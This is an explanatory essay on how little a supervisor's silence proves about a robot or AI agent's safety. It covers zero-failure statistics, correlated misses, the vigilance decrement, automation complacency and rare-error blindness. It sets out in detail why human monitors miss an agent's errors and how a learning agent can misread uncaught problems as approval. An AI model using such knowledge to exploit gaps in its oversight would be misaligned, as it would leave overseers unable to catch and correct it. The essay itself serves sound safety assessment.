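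Even a long run without intervention is weak evidence of safety when the problem is very rare. If a robot causes a serious problem once in 100,000 manoeuvres and its supervisor catches 60% of them, 1,000 manoeuvres will pass without a stop 99.4% of the time. A perfect robot would have the same record 100% of the time, so the record barely distinguishes the two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general version of this result for tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. For any fixed scoring rule and test budget, there is a harm rate below which finding zero harms is not informative evidence of safety. With the budget fixed, the only remedy is more sensitive detection, such as a stricter judge that also flags borderline outputs and so has more events to count. The robot's supervisor could likewise flag every pass that was too close,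 as well as those she had to stop.

### What the 95% means

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that, in the classical sense, the bound means that if the true failure rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate the probability that the rate is below the bound, an assessor must start with a prior, a distribution describing how likely she thought each rate was before the test.

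The simplest prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With perfect detection, Littlewood and Strigini's formula then gives an expected failure probability of 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, or about 0.1% for 1,000 runs. A catch rate of 60% raises this to about 0.17%. The 95% upper bound from this prior is again almost exactly 3/(nd), where d is the catch rate, so the two readings give nearly the same number here.

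The conclusion depends on the choice of prior, especially when there are no failures to learn from. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to supposedly neutral priors, because different ones give conflicting advice, and to upper 95% bounds, because a deliberately cautious figure can lead to a bad decision when someone uses it later. It recommends putting all the available knowledge into the prior. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns that a full prior contains assumptions nobody can justify, and that with few or no failures the conclusion is very sensitive to them. It instead uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the few things she can defend, such as 75% confidence that the system meets a target, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

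A cautious approach seems better for a supervised robot, because a robot that starts out optimistic can take a lack of interventions as approval and become more optimistic, even when nobody was checking.

### If nobody was watching

The bound 3/(nd) assumes that misses are independent. Misses from inattention can be independent, as when the supervisor glances away during a random tenth of the manoeuvres. Her catch rate then drops from 60% to 54%, and the bound for 1,000 manoeuvres rises from 0.50% to 0.56%. A 10% chance that she was not watching at all, perhaps because she had left the room with the video feed running, is a much bigger problem. Every miss in the session would then have the same cause, and more manoeuvres would add no information about whether she was there.

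Consider two candidate policies, a good one that never causes a problem and a bad one with a problem rate of 2%, and suppose that they are equally likely at the start. The supervisor makes no false stops. The good policy always produces a silent record. The bad one does so if she is absent, which has probability 0.1, or if she is present and misses whatever goes wrong. The likelihood ratio for the bad policy is therefore

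0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − pd)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the record grows, but the first stays at 0.1, so the ratio never falls below that, however long the agent goes without intervention. Starting from even odds, the probability of the bad policy never falls below 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

The table shows the probability that the policy is the bad one, given a record with no stops. The last column assumes that the supervisor, when present, also stops 1% of acceptable manoeuvres.

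| Manoeuvres without a stop | Certainly watching, no false stops | 10% chance of absence, no false stops | 10% chance of absence, 1% false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 23% | 27% | 32% |
| 250 | 5% | 13% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 9% | 49% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 9% | 50% |

In the last column, the probability of the bad policy falls to a minimum of about 31% after roughly 135 manoeuvres without intervention, then rises back to its starting value of 50%. A supervisor who needlessly halts one acceptable manoeuvre in a hundred would be expected to make about ten stops in 1,000 manoeuvres, even with a perfect robot. A log of that length without a single stop is far better explained by the supervisor's absence, which is no evidence about the robot.

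Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same reversal in police line-ups. They took error rates from experiments with witnesses and added a small chance that the police had run the line-up badly, so that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect whether or not he was guilty. If the odds of guilt start even and there is a 1% chance of a bad line-up, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain. After a certain point, each additional witness who agrees makes guilt less likely, because in a fair line-up somebody should have failed to pick him. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

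They assume in their model that a bad line-up misleads every witness, but concede that the police might get it right for some witnesses and not others. Similarly, a supervisor's failure might affect some manoeuvres and not others. If two people who have no contact with each other each watch half the manoeuvres, and each has a 10% chance of being absent, the lowest possible ratio falls from 0.1 to 0.01. It falls much less if the same thing could make both fail, such as a frozen camera or a training course that never mentioned cyclists.

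*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that test runs are independent. In one example, an assessor who is 75% confident that a system meets its engineering goal watches it pass test after test. Her confidence that it meets the required standard rises at first and then falls. Salako and Zhao explain that a long run of successes can also be a bad sign, because the tests may be unusually easy or whatever judges them may miss some failures.

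If the system might be completely free of faults, as a simple reactor protection system might, her confidence doesn't fall but levels off at

θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ₂).

Here θ is her initial confidence that the system has no faults, b is the failure probability she wants to rule out, and φ₂ is her initial confidence that failures tend to come in runs. If θ is 0.5 and φ₂ is 0.05 (the even chance of a bad policy multiplied by the 10% chance of an absent supervisor), her confidence levels off at 91% because b is tiny, leaving the same 9% of doubt. The model describes runs of failures rather than runs of misses, but the arithmetic is identical because in both cases one hidden condition could account for the whole clean record.

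In some of their scenarios, Salako and Zhao find that a system with no failures deserves less confidence than one with a few. The delivery robot's log illustrates why. If its 22 stops are spread through the session, they rule out that the supervisor was absent the whole time, and even the ten needless stops help to rule this out.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Thirty years earlier, Ammann, Brilliant and Knight reached a related conclusion about missed failures in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (1992). Testing can still put a very low upper bound on the failure probability, but confidence in that bound cannot rise above a certain level unless the tester makes very strong assumptions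 about error detection. They thought such assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice, so they considered this kind of testing useful only where very high confidence isn't needed.

### When silence is strong evidence

According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, failure-free hours count towards a safety claim for software only if the software does not change during those hours, the operating conditions match those of its intended use, and every failure is detected. A robot that learns while it works breaks the first condition. When a human supervisor is responsible for detecting failures, a high measured catch rate can substitute for perfect detection.

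The catch rate has to be measured rather than assumed, because it can vary widely between tasks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of coding agents, it was 39% overall, 8% on the worst task and 75% on the best. If a programmer accepts 100 pieces of agent-written code without objection, the upper bound on the share with a serious defect is about 8% at the overall catch rate, 4% at the best and 37% at the worst.

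Using an average catch rate doesn't remove this uncertainty. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor is equally likely to be a good one who catches 95% of problems or a poor one who catches 25%, so her average catch rate is 60%. If her catch rate were known to be 60%, 1,000 manoeuvres without a stop would put the 95% upper bound on the robot's problem rate at 0.5%. But with this uncertainty about the supervisor, a robot with that problem rate would get through 1,000 manoeuvres without a stop about 15% of the time rather than 5%, because a poor supervisor would often miss every problem.

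The catch rate also has to be much the same for every kind of problem. Littlewood and Strigini let it vary with the failure rate, but it can also vary with the type of failure, as it may have done for the *Q-OIL* participants, who tended to react to stalling. If the delivery robot's 20 problems were ten stalls and ten close passes, a supervisor who caught 95% of the stalls and 25% of the close passes would have a catch rate of 60%. Of the eight problems she missed, seven or eight would be close passes. After 1,000 manoeuvres with no stops, she could put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of stalls and 1.2% on the rate of close passes, which are more dangerous.

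## Why supervisors notice less over time and as they come to trust the machine

The upper bound 3/(nd) treats the supervisor's catch rate, d, as constant. Experiments since the 1940s show that people who watch for rare signals usually catch fewer of them as time passes, often within the first half-hour. People also check a machine less once it has proved reliable, so a good record can lower the catch rate.

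### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Despite extensive training and strong motivation, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer that moved in single steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped a double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

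Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. Across many later tasks, at least half of the decline came in the first 15 minutes, and nearly all of it within 20 to 35. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two, over 80 and 120 minutes.

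Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The delivery robot supervisor's employer can tell her to concentrate, but can't give her feedback on the problems she misses, because nobody knows about them.

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton looked for the same effect in drivers in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants watched for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. They reacted more slowly at the end of the drive than at the beginning and, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), detected 30% fewer hazards.

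A fall of that size would take the robot supervisor's catch rate from 60% to 42%. If the robot's behaviour stayed the same, her justified stops would drop from 12 per 1,000 manoeuvres to about eight. An engineer who plotted stops against time would conclude that the robot had improved.

The same researchers ran a second experiment with 60 drivers. The simulated car drove itself along a straight, foggy road past other cars waiting at junctions, and the driver pressed a button whenever one of them stuck out into the lane, as about one in 19 did. Detection fell from the first ten minutes to the second ten, then levelled off. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) put the decline at up to 21% after 40 minutes.

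These drivers only had to press a button, which is easier than deciding to take the wheel. The road was also much busier than a real one. In the faster version, a stopped car appeared every two seconds and stayed visible for a third of a second, so each driver judged 1,200 cars in 40 minutes, of which 64 were dangerous. The task was more like watching Mackworth's clock than driving on a motorway, and the percentages may not carry over to real driving.

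Performance doesn't always decline. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people who monitored three displays got worse from the first signal. Training may explain some of the difference, because the decline disappeared in a task that people had practised over several hundred trials until it was automatic.

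Supervisors of robots can even improve over time. Wang and colleagues found that people correcting a robot arm missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the 64 trials than in the second. The arm failed in at least a quarter of the trials, so these people had frequent errors to learn from, while the supervisor of a good delivery robot has few.

### Seeing less or acting less readily

Psychologists disagree about what changes when detection falls. Most use signal detection theory, in which each event makes an impression of some strength on the observer, and she responds if that strength exceeds a cutoff, her *criterion*. Her *sensitivity* is the difference between the average strength of impressions from signals and from harmless events, relative to how much the impressions vary. She may catch less because her sensitivity has dropped, because her criterion has become stricter,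 or because her attention has lapsed and she gets no impression at all.

See and colleagues' 1995 meta-analysis, which *The vigilance decrement* summarises, found evidence of a loss of sensitivity. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, the researchers divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the experiment's random variation. The average was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. The size of the loss varied widely, and in some kinds of task it was near zero when events came slowly and large when they came quickly.

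Earlier experiments had found a loss of sensitivity only under particular conditions. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman had people listen for a rare target among sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. For some, the target was a tone hidden in a burst of noise. For others, it was a tone slightly louder than the usual one, so they had to remember how loud the usual one was. Detections and false alarms declined in every group, but sensitivity declined only in people who had to compare sounds with a remembered loudness 30 times a minute. A supervisor judging whether the robot is passing closer to people than usual is also comparing what they see with a remembered standard.

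Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of the reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts. Observers in most vigilance experiments make almost no false alarms. If such an observer becomes stricter, her detections fall but her false alarms can barely fall, so the standard formulas show a loss of sensitivity. To test this, the researchers asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals and included some names of other creatures to provoke false alarms. When they analysed only the targets and these lures, they found that the criterion became stricter over time and sensitivity didn't change.

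The 2025 review calls it unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses altogether, and notes that Thomson, Besner and Smilek ignored much of the literature. But a 2026 conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached a similar conclusion to Thomson and colleagues, as its title indicates. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large vigilance dataset with a method that separates all three causes, and found evidence of lapses in place of the earlier evidence of lost sensitivity.

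This dispute matters less for interpreting silence than one might expect. Suppose that, for one of these reasons, the delivery robot's supervisor goes from catching 60% of problems to catching 40%, while the robot's problem rate stays at 2%. The table assumes that impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that lapses affect a third of the manoeuvres.

| Supervisor | Catch rate | False-stop rate | Stops per 1,000 manoeuvres | Chance of a problem after silence | Chance of a problem after a stop |
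|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 60% | 1% | 22 | 0.8% | 55% |
| Stricter criterion | 40% | 0.2% | 10 | 1.2% | 78% |
| Lower sensitivity | 40% | 1% | 18 | 1.2% | 45% |
| Lapses of attention | 40% | 0.7% | 15 | 1.2% | 55% |

The absence of a stop loses the same amount of value as evidence under either explanation, because harmless manoeuvres nearly always pass without a stop anyway. The explanations differ more in their effect on the stops themselves. A supervisor who needs stronger signs of trouble before intervening makes fewer than half as many stops, and an engineer could easily mistake the drop for progress. Her remaining stops are better evidence of trouble than before. Lapses weaken a long record further, because the misses within one lapse are not independent.

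### Exhaustion or boredom

For decades, researchers have debated two explanations for the decrement. One is that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The other is that watching gives people too little to do, so their alertness falls or their minds wander.

Grier et al. (2003) describe boredom as the traditional explanation, which assumed that watching was tedious but undemanding. They cite contrary studies in which people rated vigilance tasks high on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Three proponents of the exhaustion theory, quoted in Gawron's *The Watching* (2019), even called underload "a myth". The driving experiments also support the exhaustion theory. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's drivers reported high workload and stress, and in the second experiment they detected fewer hazards when cars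 appeared more often or on an unpredictable side of the road. If boredom were the cause, a busier task should have helped.

Some of the evidence for understimulation is physiological. Gawron lists studies in which people with lower bodily arousal detected fewer signals, and others in which nicotine, caffeine or loud noise reduced the decline in detection over time. But she also notes that newly trained operators seem more motivated and alert than experienced ones, yet their detection declines more, which is hard for the arousal theory to explain.

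*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews 20 papers on drivers who had to monitor partial automation and had no other task. Drivers often rated their workload lower after a partially automated drive than after driving manually, and reported less engagement and more mind-wandering. The review also cites an analysis of one such car on real roads, where the driver had to interact with the car only once every 150 to 250 miles.

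Drivers rate monitoring as demanding in one set of studies and as less demanding than driving in the other. Both can be true because the tasks differ. Judging a car every two seconds is tiring, while watching an empty motorway for 150 miles is dull, though it may still take effort to keep one's eyes on it. All but two of the papers that McWilliams and Ward reviewed used simulators, so neither explanation has been tested much on real roads. According to the 2025 review, no single explanation is likely to account for the effect, and several causes often operate at once.

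A third explanation for the decline in detection is that observers adjust to how rare the signals are. At first they expect too many signals and respond too readily, then they cut back until the number of responses matches the number of signals. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this. The adjustment lowers detection even when observers aren't tired. A supervisor fresh from a training course full of staged emergencies would go through it during her first quiet shift.

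The remedy for a supervisor's inattention depends on its cause. An exhausted supervisor needs shorter shifts and fewer things to judge. A bored one might do better with more work, such as a second robot or some paperwork, but people neglect a machine they trust when other tasks compete for their attention.

### Automation complacency

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of automation complacency agree that a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than she should, and performs worse as a result. She may miss a failure or respond to it too late. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* explains that the vigilance decrement comes with time on the task, whereas complacency comes from dealing with a highly reliable machine. A supervisor could therefore be complacent from the start of her shift.

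*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence. Forty people took part in two experiments, each made up of four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability was constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

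After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. In the other experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

The contrast between the two experiments suggests that participants could see the failures but gave the gauges less attention when they had other things to do. Constant reliability also led to poor monitoring, even when that reliability was low. A delivery robot that behaves the same way every day, mistakes included, may give its supervisor little reason to look up from her other work.

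Later research tied complacency more closely to high reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. In *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that participants monitored less well as reliability increased, and that those who trusted the system more tended to monitor it less well.

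There is some evidence against the obvious explanation that supervisors' minds wander more as they come to trust the machine. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a study by researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, predicted that more reliable automation would increase mind-wandering, but found that reliability made no difference. The study tested only 16 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

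In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. An employer therefore can't assume that an experienced supervisor will avoid it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then ask the same operator to check that the automation works. She cited Mackworth's research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A designer can add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

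Bainbridge also pointed out that when a computer makes decisions faster than a supervisor can follow, or by a method she doesn't know, she can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge added that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If the delivery robot's steering begins to pull to one side and its software corrects for this, the supervisor sees a robot driving straight until the fault becomes too large to correct. Even a perfectly attentive supervisor would not intervene before then, so the problem would appear after a long period of apparent approval.

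### The case for looking away

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove that a supervisor was complacent. A person who has several things to watch cannot look at everything at once. She does best to look often at whatever changes quickly or fails frequently, and seldom at a system that almost never fails. Even with the best possible schedule, some failures will happen between looks. To prove complacency, researchers would have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often.

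Checking a machine less often as it proves reliable can be reasonable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that engineering models of monitoring assume people attend to information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. Defining complacency as checking less than one should also implies that some reduction in checking is appropriate. A supervisor may therefore have said nothing because she had reasonably looked away from a robot that had proved reliable.

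But her reasons for looking away don't help whoever reads the log. Suppose that the delivery robot's supervisor has other work and glances at its video feed at irregular moments, r times an hour. A problem stays visible for a time w before it does harm, and if she glances during that time she stops it. The chance that no glance falls within that time is e^(−rw), which is her miss rate. Each glance costs her c in lost work, each missed problem costs L, and λ problems occur per hour. Her total cost per hour is

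cr + λL·e^(−rw).

Glancing more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest when

miss rate = c/(λLw).

If this comes to more than 1, the glances cost more than they save, and she does best not to look at all.

The best miss rate is inversely proportional to λ, the number of problems per hour. At that miss rate, she misses c/(Lw) problems per hour, however often the robot errs. For example, suppose that 1,000 manoeuvres take five hours, a problem stays visible for nine seconds, and missing one is as bad as making 250 glances.

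| Problem rate | Best time between glances | Catch rate | Justified stops | Missed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 seconds | 80% | 32 | 8 |
| 2% | 10 seconds | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 1% | 40 seconds | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| 0.8% | Never looks | 0% | 0 | 8 |

A supervisor who behaves exactly as Moray and Inagaki recommend would miss eight problems in the log whether the robot's problem rate was 4% or 0.8%. Her stops would fall from 32 to none, so the robot would appear to have gone from poor to perfect when its problem rate had only fallen by a factor of five. Below 0.8%, she would miss every problem, so the number she missed would fall with the problem rate.

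She would miss fewer problems if the stakes were higher. If missing one were as bad as the effort of 2,500 glances, she would miss fewer than one per 1,000 manoeuvres until the robot became very reliable. A supervisor who properly counted the harm to a pedestrian might never look away. But a supervisor makes the effort of looking, and an accident would mostly harm someone else, so the schedule that suits her best may include fewer glances than the pedestrian would choose.

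The calculation also assumes that she knows the robot's true problem rate. In practice she has to estimate it, most obviously from the problems she has seen. Gawron describes a theory of the vigilance decrement called the Vicious Circle Hypothesis, in which an observer misses some signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, responds less readily, and so misses more. The same can happen when a supervisor decides how often to look. Suppose that the supervisor of the robot with a 2% problem rate counts her 12 justified stops and concludes that the rate is 1.2%. The best schedule for that rate catches one problem in three, so over the next 1,000 manoeuvres she stops about seven problems and concludes that the rate is 0.7%. At that rate she does best not to look. Because she counted every manoeuvre she did not stop as acceptable, two sensible adjustments have led her to stop supervising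 a robot that still makes 20 problem manoeuvres in every 1,000.

### Whether a robot's competence changes how people correct it

These arguments predict that people will miss a larger share of a competent robot's errors, but Wang and colleagues report that participants left 11% of the weak robot arm's errors uncorrected and only 3% of the competent arm's.

The paper's other figures do not fit this result. The 30 people who supervised the weak arm faced 1,440 errors between them. If they had missed 11%, they would have made about 1,280 necessary corrections and ten or so needless ones, but the paper lists 1,411 corrections. If the labels "weak" and "competent" are swapped in the reported error rates, the expected total is about 1,450, which is much closer. For the competent arm, the paper lists 539 corrections, which matches neither the total expected from the reported rates (about 610) nor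 the total from the swapped rates (about 455) well. Wang and colleagues also report that 7% of the trials people left uncorrected with the competent arm were failures, whereas the reported rates imply about 1% and the swapped rates nearly 4%.

The labels were therefore probably mixed up, though the published figures don't prove it. If they were, people overlooked more of the competent arm's errors, as the researchers had originally predicted. The researchers also advise designers of learning algorithms to be more careful about treating a missing correction as an endorsement when the robot is highly competent, which fits this reading.

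A person's trust may also fail to keep up with changes in the machine's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), people worked with automation whose reliability changed from one block of trials to the next, and received immediate feedback on how well they were doing. The automation's initial reliability affected how much they trusted it, but their trust then declined whether it was getting better or worse.

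A supervisor who glances at her robot every 40 seconds because its problem rate used to be 1% would keep doing so after a faulty software update raised the rate to 4%. In the worked example, she would then miss 32 of the 40 problems in the next 1,000 manoeuvres. She would stop the robot eight times, fewer than the 12 times she stopped it when the rate was 2% and she was watching closely.

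## Why rare errors are missed more often, and what follows for an agent that improves

A supervisor who checks a reliable robot less often will miss more of its errors. But people also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they have no other task and aren't relying on a machine. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain what people are looking for.

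### Tools in the clutter

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested this with a laboratory task resembling airport baggage screening. Volunteers looked at overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background and reported whether one of the objects was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Two years later the same group used realistic X-ray images of luggage, and people missed 20% of targets when half of the images contained one and 46% when 2% did.

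In a further test, Wolfe and colleagues mixed targets that appeared at different rates. People missed 11% of the most common kind and 52% of the rarest. This suggests that boredom from seeing a long run of empty pictures doesn't explain the earlier results, since boredom should have affected every kind of target about equally.

### Giving up sooner or demanding more evidence

A searcher has to decide how long to look before giving up, and how closely an object must match the target before reporting it. According to a leading account, rarity makes people stop looking sooner and need more evidence to say "present".

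There is good evidence that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people correctly answered "absent" much faster at 1% prevalence than at 50%. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports an experiment in which researchers tracked people's eyes and secretly inserted the target partway through a search. When targets appeared earlier, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds sooner and inspected fewer objects. The experiment varied how quickly people found targets, not how often targets appeared, but it suggests that people learn from experience when to stop.

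Stopping early can't explain all the misses, though. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven attempts to reduce the effect, including one that forced people to respond more slowly. The only attempt that improved detection used short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a study that put targets in 98% of simulated bags. People raised more false alarms, as they would if they needed less evidence to say "present". But they didn't say "present" any faster, so people don't always rush the more frequent answer.

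*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons, so the true average may be smaller. Even so, they expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in this direction.

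### Hasty answers

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many people had seen the target and pressed the wrong key. In their 2007 experiment, 20 people looked for tools in 1,400 displays. Half of them could reverse an answer by pressing a key during the next display.

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
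|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

About 94% of the corrections were for missed tools. People without the correction key also slowed down after missing a tool, although nobody had told them they had missed it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often noticed the tool just after answering "absent" out of habit, and that rarity may not be a general cause of high miss rates.

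Their results don't rule out an effect of rarity on people who could correct themselves. That group had only ten people, so the rise from 4% to 10% could be real even though it was not statistically significant. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people frequently miss some types of rare target even when they can correct their answers.

A robot's supervisor doesn't press a key to approve each manoeuvre, so she can't answer "absent" out of habit and then regret it. But she might be slow to press the stop button for a similar reason, because she has done nothing for so long. If she realises her mistake after the robot has pulled out in front of a cyclist, it is too late to correct it.

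### Hazards on the road

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, studied searches of moving traffic rather than still luggage. They showed people dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that required an immediate response. They ran five experiments, four with 16 drivers each and one with 32. In most of them, hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in another. Drivers missed hazards about twice as often when they were rare. They had so little time to look that giving up the search early is unlikely to explain the difference.

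Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, compared these answers with danger ratings from 48 other drivers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each session they found the rating at which people reported a hazard half the time. That rating was 0.30 higher when hazards were rare, so a situation had to look considerably more dangerous before people reported it. The shift was still 0.28 when people could correct their answers, and it was 0.32 in the experiment that compared prevalences of 10% and 1%.

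Fleck and Mitroff's explanation works better for the most obvious hazards. When people could correct themselves, rarity raised the miss rate by 37 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 6 points for the most dangerous quarter, and the 6-point increase was too small to be statistically reliable. But people missed even the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare if they could not correct themselves.

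### Radiologists, baggage screeners and a phone game

Rarity seems to affect professionals too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that both radiologists and untrained volunteers missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers behind a breast-screening study puts the usual miss rate in screening at 20–30% and suggests that rarity might account for about half of those misses. The cases in the study were specially chosen, so its results don't measure how well the hospital normally performs.

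The evidence on radiologists is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 laboratory study in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. They also note that a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and reads fewer than 100 a day, whereas their own volunteers answered in under three seconds. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how much rarity shifted the criterion.

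*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of officers who had just finished training. They searched five sets of bags, with many banned objects in the fourth set and few in the others, according to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The officers detected a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and some of the gain carried over to the last. This helps to explain why some employers might plant errors for supervisors to find. Baggage screeners' miss rates can be as high as 95%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, but that figure doesn't show how much of the failure is due to rarity.

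Real threats are too rare to study in most experiments, so Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of trials from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared in less than 0.15% of trials. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of trials. People playing a phone game have little at stake, so trained screeners may do better.

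The game also shows that a supervisor's catch rate may depend on how rare each type of problem is, as well as on how rare problems are overall. Mitroff cites mammography, where cancer appears in about 0.5–1% of examinations but a particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. *Safety in numbers* (2013) found a similar pattern in a driving simulator, where some drivers met many motorcycles and few buses, and others the reverse. Each group was quicker to detect the vehicle it met more often.

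### When people widen their idea of a problem

In 2018 Levari and colleagues reported a change in the opposite direction, called *prevalence-induced concept change*. Participants judged, one at a time, whether items that varied continuously belonged to a category. As clear members of the category became rare, participants began to include items they would previously have left out. A supervisor who no longer sees near collisions might likewise stop the robot for passing a pushchair at a distance she used to accept.

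Feedback seems to largely determine whether people become stricter or more lenient about what they include in a category. Caruso and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lyu and colleagues in which people widened the category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. One explanation is that when targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that "absent" was correct, which encourages people to keep saying it. Without feedback, a long run of "absent" answers may make them doubt that they know what they are looking for.

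In visual search, removing feedback weakens the low-prevalence effect but usually doesn't reverse it. In the road experiments, the shift in the danger rating fell from 0.30 with full feedback to 0.13 with none. Lyu and colleagues found no significant shift without feedback in either experts or novices looking for cancerous blood cells. Fleck and Mitroff's participants got no feedback and still missed 31% of rare tools, but a message on the screen told them how common tools would be. This fits Caruso and colleagues' view that feedback acts by changing how many targets people expect.

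The delivery robot's supervisor gets uneven feedback. If she lets a manoeuvre continue and nothing bad happens, she will probably take that as confirmation. If she stops the robot, she often can't find out whether it would have yielded. She learns of a missed problem only if its effects are visible. In the road experiment closest to her situation, participants got feedback only when they missed a hazard, and the shift was 0.23. She is therefore more likely to show a low-prevalence effect than concept change, though the effect may be weaker than experiments with full feedback suggest. Concept change seems more plausible when problems are a matter of degree, such as how politely a robot shares a pavement.

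### From separate pictures to a continuous watch

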